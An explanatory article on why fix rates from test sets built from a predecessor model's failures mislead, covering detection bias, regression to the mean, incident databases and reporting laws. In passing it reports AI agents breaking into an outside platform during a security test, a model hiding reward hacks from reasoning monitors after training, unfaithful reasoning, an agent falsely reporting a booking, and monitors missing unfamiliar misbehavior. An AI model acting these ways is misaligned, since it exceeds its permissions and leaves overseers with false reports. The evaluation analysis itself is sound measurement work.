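# Selection effects in evaluation sets built from an earlier model's failures

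## What a failure-mined test set is and what its fix rate counts

A failure-mined test set is a collection of cases that an AI model got wrong. The developer saves these cases and later tries them on a newer model. The fix rate is the share that the newer model gets right. A new model with a fix rate of 80% may still fail more often than the old one, because the fix rate leaves out every case that the old model got right.

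A language model responds to a prompt with a reply. The prompt is a question or instruction, usually together with the earlier conversation. If the model is an agent, meaning that it can use tools, the reply may include actions such as editing a file or issuing a refund. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether the reply passes or fails. Deployment is the period when real users can use the model. The predecessor is the model whose failures the developer collected, and the successor is the newer model that is tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model, pairs the successor gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor o3, and gpt-5-main with GPT-4o.

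### How a failure becomes a test case

The procedure has five steps.

1. Somebody notices a failure. A user complains, an automated monitor raises a flag, or an employee comes across a bad reply while reading conversations.
2. A reviewer checks that the reply really was wrong, and writes down what a correct one would have to do.
3. The developer freezes the case. This means saving the prompt, the conversation before it and any files or tools the model had, and attaching a grader. The predecessor's bad reply is no longer part of the test.
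4. The successor receives the same prompt and produces its own reply.
5. The grader marks that reply, and the developer reports the share of cases that pass.

In symbols, the fix rate is

F = (recorded failures on which the successor passes) ÷ (all recorded failures).

Steps 2 and 3 take more care than they seem to. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends cases on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. It also recommends a reference solution for each case, which is a known good output that proves the case is solvable and the grader works. Each run should start from a clean environment, since leftovers from an earlier run can distort the result. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the version history of previous attempts. The grader should check what happened rather than what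 the agent reported, because a flight-booking agent can tell the customer that the booking went through when the database contains no reservation.

The fix rate also depends on what counts as a pass. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI scores each new reply on whether it contains any factual error and on whether it repeats the flagged error. A reply that avoids the flagged error but makes a different one fails on the first measure and passes on the second.

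The improvement a developer can truthfully report also depends on whether it counts claims or replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, in user-flagged conversations, the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 tended to make more claims per reply.

### Why developers reuse old failures

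One reason to build a test from a model's failures is that older tests become saturated, meaning that recent models score close to perfectly on them. By August 2025, this had happened to OpenAI's standard test for disallowed content, such as hateful material or advice on committing crimes. OpenAI wrote that the test no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety. Cases that a current model gets wrong leave room for improvement, at least for that model, so real failures are an obvious source of harder cases.

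Developers also want to keep known harms from coming back. When something worked before a change and fails after it, programmers call that a software regression. Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which start with a low pass rate because they consist of tasks the agent struggles with, from regression tests, which should have a pass rate of nearly 100%. Once the agent passes almost all the tasks in a capability test, it can "graduate" into a regression test, which the team keeps running to check that the agent can still do those tasks reliably.

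OpenAI handles jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, in a similar way. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes reproducing reported jailbreaks, applying a mitigation and then testing again.

Old failures are also easy to collect. Anthropic's engineers consider 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start, and they advise teams with a live product to look for them in the bug tracker and support queue. They argue that so few are enough at first because changes to a young agent often have large effects, which even a small sample can reveal. A mature agent may need a larger and harder set. This is good advice for a team checking whether a recent repair worked, but 50 reported failures are a poor basis for estimating how often the agent fails in general.

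### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI replaced its saturated test with the Production Benchmarks, which it introduced with its ChatGPT agent product. The cases are conversations in several languages, and most have multiple rounds of prompt and reply. A grading model checks whether the tested model's output violates the relevant OpenAI policy. OpenAI first called the score "not_unsafe". With GPT-6 Astra, it switched to a "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its text.

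OpenAI's description of the set has become more exact over time. In August 2025, OpenAI called the conversations representative of production data (real use), while noting that it had designed the set to be more challenging than the old one. By the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it was calling them representative of *challenging examples* from production data. It explained that it had built the tests around "cases in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses", and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI was still making both statements for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

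Failure rates on the benchmark can be much higher than those expected in real use. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5.2% of the benchmark's cases on sexual content, while OpenAI forecast such violations in about 0.07% of conversation turns in real use. A failure's prevalence is how often it occurs in real use. To estimate prevalence directly, a developer needs a representative sample, meaning cases drawn at random from real use whether or not any model failed on them.

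OpenAI does attempt a conversion for one other test. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a fairness test of more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, showed high rates of bias. OpenAI chose prompts about ten times as difficult as standard traffic, and it divides the measured score by ten before reporting it. This seems reasonable as a rough correction for GPT-4o-mini. It is harder to justify for later models, because ten would be the wrong divisor if a model improved a great deal on those prompts and hardly at all on everything else.

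### The cases a fix rate leaves out

Suppose a developer has 10,000 conversations and the predecessor failed 500 of them. The successor passes 400 of those 500, so the fix rate is 80%. Suppose also that the successor fails 5% of the 9,500 conversations that the predecessor handled correctly. That share is the new-failure rate, R. (The numbers are invented.) With the same cases and the same grader for both models, every conversation belongs in one of four cells:

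| | Successor passes | Successor fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor failed | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Predecessor passed | 9,025 | 475 | 9,500 |
| Total | 9,425 | 575 | 10,000 |

Total failures rose 15%, from 500 to 575, although the successor fixed four fifths of the old ones. F depends only on the first row of the table, but 475 of the successor's 575 failures are in the second row.

The general relation follows directly from the table. Write e_old and e_new for the overall failure rates of the two models. The successor's failures are either old ones that persist, which make up a share e_old(1 − F) of all cases, or new ones, which make up (1 − e_old)R. No case can be both, so the two shares add up:

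e_new = e_old(1 − F) + (1 − e_old)R

In the example this gives 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0575. Setting e_new equal to e_old and solving for R gives the break-even point, above which the successor is worse overall:

R = e_old × F ÷ (1 − e_old)

Here that is 400 ÷ 9,500, or about 4.2%. Even a perfect fix rate would raise the break-even point only to about 5.3%.

The margin shrinks quickly when failures are rare. Suppose a failure occurs in 50 of every 100,000 replies, roughly the rate OpenAI estimated by simulation for disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.5. A successor with a fix rate of 80% removes 40 of those failures, but failing on just 0.04% of the other 99,950 replies, about one in 2,500, would cancel the gain. Serious harms tend to be rare, so a very small R can undo a high fix rate in the cases where a developer would most like to quote one.

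A successor model can easily develop new failures while fixing old ones. Anthropic ran into this problem when it built tests for web search in its Claude chatbot. A model that never searches will get the weather wrong. If the test set contains only failures like this, the easiest way to pass is to search for everything, including who founded Apple, which the model already knows. A model that did this would have a fix rate of 100% on the test set. The team therefore tested both when the model should search and when it shouldn't, and needed many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests to find a balance.

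Published scores often do not contain enough information to fill in the table. On the harassment category of the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI reported a score of 0.790 for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 0.822 for GPT-5.5, so the failure rate fell from 21.0% to 17.8%. The fix rate would be about 15% if GPT-5.5 fixed cases amounting to 3.2% of the set and broke nothing, but it could be as high as 100% if GPT-5.5 fixed all of its predecessor's failures and failed on a completely different 17.8% of the set. The true rate is presumably somewhere between, but to calculate it, readers would need the developer to publish the results case by case, or at least the four cell counts.

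These scores also show that a failure-mined set can include cases that a given predecessor passed. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed most of the harassment cases and all of the extremism cases. The share of the whole set that a successor passes is therefore a different quantity from F, which counts only the cases that a given predecessor failed.

### What a fix rate can show

A fix rate does show whether particular known failures persist. In the worked example, engineers can reproduce the 100 conversations that the successor still fails, look for a common cause and decide whether any failure is bad enough to delay a release. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that the 500 cases are unrepresentative. If a chatbot once gave a user dangerous medical advice, its developer needs to know whether the next version gives the same advice to the same question, however unusual the question was.

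A pass is weaker evidence than a repeated failure, because models vary from run to run. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time. It has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, but it would most likely pass a single run, and the task would then count as fixed.

Even a perfect score over many runs is evidence only about the situation tested. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026, the company built a test with the same kind of temptation. It gave models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target in the surrounding test system that they were not supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is good evidence that the successor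 does not repeat the behavior under these conditions. OpenAI cautions that the result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings, because the test involves only two planted services.

The way developers choose the cases can further distort a fix rate. People record only some failures, the predecessor may have failed a case by chance, labels may be wrong, and the test set may target one model's weak points. Training on the saved cases can also inflate the fix rate, and even an accurate fix rate can become outdated if people start using the model differently.

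## Which failures are noticed, reported and recorded

A developer can save only the failures it finds out about, and some kinds are much easier to notice than others. A failure-mined set therefore contains too many of the easily noticed kinds. If the successor has improved mainly on those, its fix rate will overstate its overall improvement.

A failure has to pass through at least four filters to become a test case. A person or a monitor has to notice it. Somebody has to report it to the developer. The employee who reads the report has to judge the failure important enough to keep. An engineer then has to reproduce it, which is hard when the original conversation is missing or the model makes the mistake only occasionally. If a mistake appears in one run out of ten, an engineer who tries the prompt three times has a 73% chance of never seeing it.

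The effects of these filters multiply. Suppose one kind of failure has a 90% chance of getting through each of the four filters and another kind has a 50% chance. About 66% of the first kind will reach the test set, but only about 6% of the second. The ratio is more than ten to one, although each filter favors the first kind by less than two to one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) describes a similar series of filters for public databases of AI incidents. It has six stages, including one in which somebody must recognize the harm as an AI failure.

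### How uneven detection distorts the fix rate

Let N be the number of failures of a given type, d the share of them that gets through every filter, and f the share that the successor fixes. On average the set will hold N × d cases of that type, so it samples failures in proportion to how often they occur times how often the developer detects them. Adding up over all types (Σ), the fix rate is

F = Σ(N × d × f) ÷ Σ(N × d)

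The true reduction in the predecessor's failures, which I will call T in the formulas below, leaves out d:

T = Σ(N × f) ÷ Σ N

Both formulas ignore new failures. They also assume that, within a type, the successor fixes detected and undetected failures equally often.

Suppose the earlier model has 100 failures of type A and 100 of type B, and the developer detects 90% of the type A failures and 10% of the type B failures. Suppose also that its successor has none of the type A failures but still has all of the type B failures.

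| | Type A | Type B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that occurred | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Failures in the test set | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Test cases the successor fixes | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| All failures the successor fixes | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The fix rate is 90%, but the successor has removed only 50% of the failures. The fix rate can also be lower than the true reduction. A successor that fixed every B and no A would have a fix rate of 10%, although it would also have removed 50% of the failures.

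The size of the error follows from the two formulas:

F − T = Cov(d, f) ÷ (average d)

Cov(d, f) is the covariance between detection and repair across all failures. It is positive when the successor tends to fix the types of failure that the developer detects more often. In the example it is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20, and dividing by the average detection rate of 0.5 gives the gap of 40 percentage points.

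The fix rate is biased when the types of failure that are detected more often are also fixed more often. This is probably the case in most companies, because engineers work on the failures they know about. A low detection rate doesn't cause bias by itself. A developer that detected 1% of every type would estimate the fix rate correctly on average, though from a small sample.

Complaints after the release won't reveal the error either. If people use the successor as they used the predecessor, and the same detectors are running, the developer will record 10 failures where it used to record 100. This drop doesn't independently confirm the 90%, because both figures undercount the same failures. A developer that knew the detection rates could correct for this by giving each B more weight, but to learn those rates it would first have to find out how many Bs it had missed.

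### Errors that users flag

Users read far more of a model's replies than a developer's staff could, but they can flag only the factual errors they recognize. A user will probably spot a mistake about their own profession but may well believe one about an unfamiliar disease. Users are therefore least likely to flag the errors they believe, which are arguably the worst ones.

In OpenAI's test on user-flagged conversations, GPT-5.5's advantage over GPT-5.4 was 23% when measured by claim but 3% by reply. Making more claims per reply can shrink the gain measured by reply. In a hypothetical case where each reply contains 10 claims, and each claim has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 65% of replies contain at least one error. With 13 claims and a 7.5% chance of error, the figure is 64%, so a user is almost as likely to receive a reply worth flagging even though each claim is a quarter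 less likely to be wrong.

OpenAI doesn't say whether it generated fresh GPT-5.4 replies for this comparison or scored old ones, but it very likely generated fresh ones. The conversations come from users of several earlier models, so GPT-5.4 cannot have written all the original replies, and OpenAI takes its comparison values from the latest versions of its older models. Also, if the baseline had been the flagged replies, nearly all of them would have contained an error, and the 3% reduction would leave GPT-5.5 with errors in about 97% of its replies, which seems too high.

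Because both models generate fresh replies, the test compares them reasonably fairly on these conversations. It does not measure how many of GPT-5.4's failures were fixed, since GPT-5.4 may never have failed many of the cases. It is also limited to the kinds of error that users notice. OpenAI claims no more than this, and describes the conversations as especially prone to errors and unrepresentative of ordinary use.

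### Failures that automatic monitors catch

An automatic monitor can read every transcript, but its designers have to tell it what to look for. OpenAI uses a model to monitor its internal coding agents. The model categorizes misbehavior and rates its severity from 0 to 4. Human reviewers mainly read the transcripts rated 3 or 4.

The monitor does well on familiar problems. OpenAI took 21 real transcripts that it had labeled as severity 3 and ran the monitor on each ten times. The monitor gave a rating of 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%.

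To estimate how well the monitor would detect a new kind of misbehavior, OpenAI removed all or nearly all of a category's description from the monitor's instructions and reran the monitor on examples from that category. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity-3 cases 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. Most of these cases would therefore have fallen below the level that people mainly review, usually because the monitor underrated them rather than missed them.

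In terms of the A and B example, reviewers might see about 98 of 100 severe failures of a familiar kind but fewer than 50 of 100 of an unfamiliar kind. Even this may be too optimistic, because all the examples came from traffic that OpenAI had already labeled, so none was strange enough to have escaped everyone's attention. OpenAI says it is building further stages to pick out unusual cases among those rated 1 or 2, which would address the weakness the experiment found.

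### When training hides failures from the detector

The calculation so far treats detection rates as fixed. They can change from one model to the next, and training can change them.

Google has measured such a change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or reward hacks (ways of scoring well on a task without properly doing it), was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%. Features of the model's solutions that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from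 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, if the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, 126 at the end. The number it mentioned fell from 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A developer that found shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have recorded 10% fewer failures from a model that took 26% more shortcuts. A developer that only counted the related terms would have been misled even more.

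In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and Google didn't use it for any production model, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

GPT-5.5 showed a milder version of the problem. In one of OpenAI's tests, a patient suggests their own diagnosis. GPT-5.5 discussed the suggestion warily in its reasoning and did not visibly cite it as evidence, so a monitor that read the reasoning classified the suggestion as unused. Across many replies, however, the model was more likely to choose the patient's diagnosis as its final answer. OpenAI concluded that the reasoning had become less faithful to what the model was doing.

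If the grader for a failure-mined set relies on the model's reasoning, the successor can pass an old case by taking the same shortcut without mentioning it. A grader that inspects the finished work is more likely to catch the shortcut.

### Public incident databases

Researchers outside the AI companies rarely have access to user flags or internal monitors, so they mostly depend on public databases. The best known are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. When Mengesha and colleagues compared them in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

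Much of the difference comes from how the two projects collect their material. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, most of whom send in an article after happening to read it. Human editors review the submissions. Of its 5,866 submissions, 123 named contributors sent 4,932, or about 40 each. The OECD monitor takes groups of related articles from a news service and uses language models to classify them. It works in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after the first reports can create a second entry for the same event.

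Both projects depend on news coverage. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out that the press prefers surprising or controversial stories, that volunteers submit only a very small fraction of the incidents the press reports, and that nearly all the articles are in English. They conclude that the AI Incident Database is neither a complete nor representative record of AI harms.

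Incident records miss some kinds of harm more than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found that collecting reported incidents favors sudden and legally visible events. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot seldom produces a single event for a newspaper to report. Every account in the study came from a third party, such as a journalist or a regulator, rather than from a child.

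Problems that companies discover in their own testing are probably underrepresented too. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) attributes this partly to companies having little incentive, and often no obligation, to publish them. The misuse figures that companies do publish partly reflect how much they spend on detection, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). A company that doubles its monitoring staff may report more incidents even if its product has become safer.

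Most public entries would also fail the last filter, because nobody could reproduce them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the databases lack activity logs and details of the system and the agent's tools. Developers have these records for their own products, but outsiders who want to know whether a new model repeats an old failure usually have only a news story to work from.

### Counts without denominators

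Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate, because calculating one also requires knowing how often people used the system.

The United States accounts for 46.9% of the incidents in AIAAIC, another public repository, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). That share might reflect English-language reporting or how much Americans use AI, and the count alone can't show which. Company rankings have the same problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, found that OpenAI had more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet, Google's parent. Both companies have enormous numbers of users, so the ranking is weak evidence that their models are worse than others.

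Aviation and drug safety have dealt with this problem for much longer. A drug regulator that receives 200 reports of liver damage cannot tell how dangerous the drug is without knowing how many people took it. A news story about the drug may also increase reports without any change in the risk. Mengesha and colleagues credit systematic monitoring with improving safety in both fields. They recommend two practices from epidemiology: fixing the definition of a case in advance, and estimating exposure (the number of opportunities for harm) separately from harm.

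They apply this to conversations in which US users sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. After removing duplicates and general trend stories from the OECD monitor's results, they had one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. They then estimated how many such conversations took place and in how many the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
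|---|---|---|
| Individual cases from the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a failure | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated failure rate | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, the number of failures rose by about 70% while the failure rate fell by nearly half. Someone who looked only at the recorded cases might conclude instead that chatbots had become three times as dangerous.

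I would trust the direction of the trend more than the absolute numbers. To estimate failure rates, Mengesha and colleagues took figures that OpenAI had published for *challenging* conversations about self-harm and applied them to all self-harm conversations on all chatbots. If ordinary conversations are easier for the models, the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are too high. This is the same mistake as treating a score on a test set built from failures as a rate in real use, and it is easy to make when a company publishes figures only for the harder conversations. In their simulation, there was a 59% probability that exposure was rising while harm per conversation was falling.

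### What the new reporting laws will add

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report some failures to the state. This should weaken the reporting filter, since a company can no longer lawfully keep a qualifying incident to itself, but very few failures will qualify.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

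- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through specified acts such as a cyberattack
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
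- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The last kind doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it. The duty covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must report within 15 days of discovering an incident, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also submit reports.

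The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same four-part definition but shortens the usual deadline to 72 hours. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Wrong medical advice, invented citations and most other failures in a typical failure-mined set fall far outside these definitions. The reports will also contain little that a tester could use. Both states ask for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not for the prompt or the agent's logs.

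Outsiders will see even less, because both laws exempt the reports from public-records requests. California will publish anonymized totals each year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that California's report will therefore not identify the models. Without the names, nobody outside government and the companies can check whether a successor has fixed its predecessor's failure.

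The laws regulate reporting more than detection. In California, the 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly will have less to report. Large developers must publish how they identify critical incidents, which may put some pressure on those with the weakest monitoring.

### Why incident-based sets are still useful

Random samples, however, rarely contain rare events. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on work from its internal coding agents, the monitor rated about 0.01% of the results, or one in 10,000, as severity 3. A random sample of 1,000 results would have about a 90% chance of containing no such case. OpenAI would need a sample of about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. It tested its monitor on 21 severity-3 transcripts, and collecting that many through random sampling would take about 210,000 results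 on average.

For harms ten or a hundred times rarer, finding cases by random sampling is impractical. A lawsuit or news report can reveal such a harm after it happens once, along with consequences that don't appear in the conversation, such as an injury days later. Incident databases favor cases of acute physical harm, which makes them poor at measuring rates but helps here, because a developer has good reason to test for that kind of harm first.

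Mengesha and colleagues use the databases in a similarly limited way, treating recorded incidents as a lower bound on the harm and a source of detail about how it happens. A developer can treat its own incident-based set the same way.

This defense doesn't apply to slow harms such as emotional dependence. They seldom produce an incident that anyone would report, and a random sample of single conversations could easily miss them too, because they may develop over months.

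## Regression to the mean: why the old model also improves on its own failures

Even if a developer recorded every failure, some of those cases would pass when it ran the unchanged predecessor on them again. The share that pass is the same-model fix rate. It can exceed 80%, so a successor's fix rate means little without the predecessor's rate on a rerun of the same cases.

The cause is regression to the mean. Cases picked for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the next time if the result was partly luck. The students with the lowest marks on one exam will, on average, do a little better on the next, because some of them were unlucky the first time.

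### Why the same prompt can pass and fail

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely token, replies to the same prompt often differ, probably because tiny rounding errors vary with how the servers group requests.

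A small difference early in a reply can decide the outcome. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B on one programming task at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical, then the wording diverged slightly. One run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

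Such reversals are common. *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web-programming agents, ran one model twice on the same 980 tasks at temperature zero, and 113 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. For another model, 12.7% changed.

Graders' verdicts also vary between runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four grading models compare the same pairs of replies ten times, also at temperature zero. The main grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reversed about 5% of its verdicts overall, and about 40% on the items where its verdicts were not all the same. Reversal rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for the least consistent grader.

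Gemini's reversals mostly averaged out, so they hardly affected its overall ranking of the models. They don't average out in a failure-mined set, because the developer keeps only the replies marked "fail". Suppose 500 of 10,000 replies are actually bad, and a grader gets a random 2% of its verdicts wrong. It will mark 490 bad replies and 190 good ones as failures. If it grades those 680 replies again, about 196 of them, or 29%, will pass, even though neither the model nor its replies have changed.

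### Deriving the same-model fix rate

Each prompt i has a failure probability, p_i, which is the share of runs that would end in a "fail" verdict if the developer ran the prompt a very large number of times. It includes both the model's randomness and the grader's random mistakes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a similar setup, in which each task has its own success probability that testers estimate from repeated attempts.

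Suppose the developer runs every prompt once and saves those that fail.

1. Prompt i enters the set with probability p_i, so the expected size of the set is Σp_i.
2. If runs are independent, prompt i enters the set and then fails again with probability p_i × p_i. The expected number of repeat failures is Σp_i².
3. The share of saved prompts that fail again is therefore Σp_i² ÷ Σp_i, which equals E[p²] ÷ E[p], where E stands for the average over all prompts.

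The rest pass, so

same-model fix rate = 1 − E[p²] ÷ E[p]

Suppose a model always fails 50 of 1,000 prompts, fails another 500 one time in ten, and never fails the remaining 450. A single run will produce about 100 failures, roughly 50 from each of the first two groups. If the same model is rerun on those 100 prompts, the 50 it always fails will fail again, but only about 5 of the other 50 will. The same-model fix rate is therefore about 45%.

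The same-model fix rate also depends on how much p varies between prompts. If m is the average of p and v is its variance, then E[p²] = m² + v, and the formula gives m + v/m for the share that fails again. If every prompt has the same failure probability, v is zero and the saved prompts are no harder than the others. They fail again at the model's ordinary rate, m, so the same-model fix rate is 1 − m, the highest it can be for a given m. At the other extreme, if each prompt either always fails or never does, every saved prompt fails again and the same-model fix rate is zero.

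### Two models that both fail 10% of the time

A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe how failure probabilities vary between prompts. It has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a ÷ (a + b). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses it to model how a language model's chance of success varies between problems.

If p follows Beta(a, b) across all prompts, it follows Beta(a + 1, b) across the prompts that failed once. Their average failure probability is (a + 1) ÷ (a + b + 1), and so

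same-model fix rate = b ÷ (a + b + 1)

Compare a model with concentrated failures, Beta(0.1, 0.9), and a model with scattered failures, Beta(1, 9):

| | Concentrated | Scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Prompts that fail less than 1% of the time | 62% | 9% |
| Prompts that fail more than half the time | 8% | 0.2% |
| Same-model fix rate | 45% | 82% |
| Same-model fix rate if the developer saves only prompts that failed twice out of two | 30% | 75% |

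The concentrated model handles most prompts almost perfectly and fails often on a few. A failure is strong evidence that the prompt is one of those few. The scattered model makes occasional mistakes on nearly every prompt, so a failure is little evidence that the prompt is especially hard for it.

Suppose a successor has a fix rate of 80%. That is a large improvement over the concentrated model, which would score 45% on its own failures, but it is slightly lower than the scattered model would score on its own failures.

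Neither predecessor improves when it is run again. With 10,000 prompts, each model fails about 1,000 on each run. On the second run, the concentrated model passes about 450 of its old failures, but it also fails about 450 of the 9,000 prompts it passed before. That is a new-failure rate of 5%, the break-even point for a fix rate of 45%. A developer who reran only the saved failures would see the 450 new passes but miss the 450 new failures.

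Requiring two failures before saving a prompt helps, but it shrinks the concentrated model's set from 1,000 prompts to 550 and the scattered model's to about 180. Even for the concentrated model, the developer would have to require eight failures out of eight to bring the same-model fix rate down to 10%. Requiring repeated failures also discards intermittent ones, which can do a lot of harm. A prompt that fails one time in twenty will probably be left out, but if a million people use it, about 50,000 of them will get a bad reply.

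Deployment, by contrast, tends to raise the same-model fix rate, because many users may ask nearly the same question and a single bad reply can be enough to put it in the test set. If the concentrated model attempted each prompt five times, and the developer saved every prompt it failed at least once, the rate would rise from 45% to about 59%.

### How often current models reverse a failure

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) observed regression to the mean directly by repeating 50 tasks that already had saved results. The saved run tended to be better than the repeats on tasks recorded as successes and worse on tasks recorded as failures. The two effects nearly cancelled, so the average score over all tasks barely changed.

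The same thing happened on *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer screen. GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed result between runs. About 24 of its 132 first-run failures became passes, a same-model fix rate of 18%, and about 24 passes became failures.

Other sources report how many tasks a model always passed, never passed or sometimes passed, which is enough to put limits on the same-model fix rate. If a task failed f times and passed s times in n runs, the chance that one randomly chosen run failed and a second passed is f × s ÷ (n × (n − 1)). The rate is the sum of these chances over all tasks, divided by the average number of failures per run.

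The table applies this calculation to four more tests. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers business workflows, *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) covers a scientific simulator, and *AgentLens* (2026) covers coding. *CausalDS* (2026) covers cause-and-effect questions about data. From its harder exam, the table uses the 97 tasks that have a yes-or-no verdict. A range shows the lowest and highest rates consistent with the published figures.

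| Test and model | Runs | Never passed | Sometimes passed | Always passed | Same-model fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 106 | 160 | 241 | 5–24% |
| *ComponentBench*, GPT-5 mini | 2 | 108 | 48 | 122 | 18% |
| *CausalDS*, GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 5 | 8 | 84 | 26–35% |
| *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, GPT-5.1 | 4 | 40 | 118 | 42 | 23–42% |
| *CausalDS*, GPT-5.5 | 3 | 9 | 26 | 62 | 33–49% |
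| *AgentLens*, GLM-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 16 | 15 | 23–76% |

GPT-5.5, a recent predecessor, failed 35 of the 97 *CausalDS* tasks at least once in three runs, but only 9 in all three. A developer that saved GPT-5.5's failures from a single run could expect the same model to "fix" between a third and a half of them on a rerun.

Some systems vary less from run to run. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) ran ten models five times each on particle-physics software tasks and scored the outputs with a deterministic program. In 82.5% of the 280 combinations of model and task, all five runs got the same result.

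A model's safety decisions can also vary from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts the random choices). The model's decision to refuse, partly comply or comply changed at least once on 32% of the prompts, or 27% when a different model graded the responses. If a developer saves a prompt because the model complied once, a later refusal may therefore be due to chance rather than a repair.

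Some kinds of failure are much more persistent than others. Across twelve models, *CausalDS* counted how many of the tasks that failed at least once in three runs failed in all three. The share was 52% for mistakes in data analysis, 36% for mistakes in reasoning, and only 8% for cases where the agent crashed or never submitted a usable answer. A new model could therefore seem to have nearly eliminated crashes when almost any model, including the old one, would have passed most of those cases on another try.

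These tests probably understate the problem for failures collected in deployment. The same-model fix rate can't exceed the model's overall pass rate, so GPT-5 mini's fix rate on *ComponentBench* could not have exceeded 52.5%. When a failure occurs in 50 of every 100,000 replies, the limit is 99.95%. The actual rate might still be low if the failures come from a few prompts that nearly always go wrong, but developers would have to measure it to know.

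### A drop in accuracy that was partly chance

Selection on a noisy measurement has misled AI researchers before. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs for testing programs that recognize images. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original. One possible explanation was that years of work on the original test had produced models that were better at that test than at recognizing images in general.

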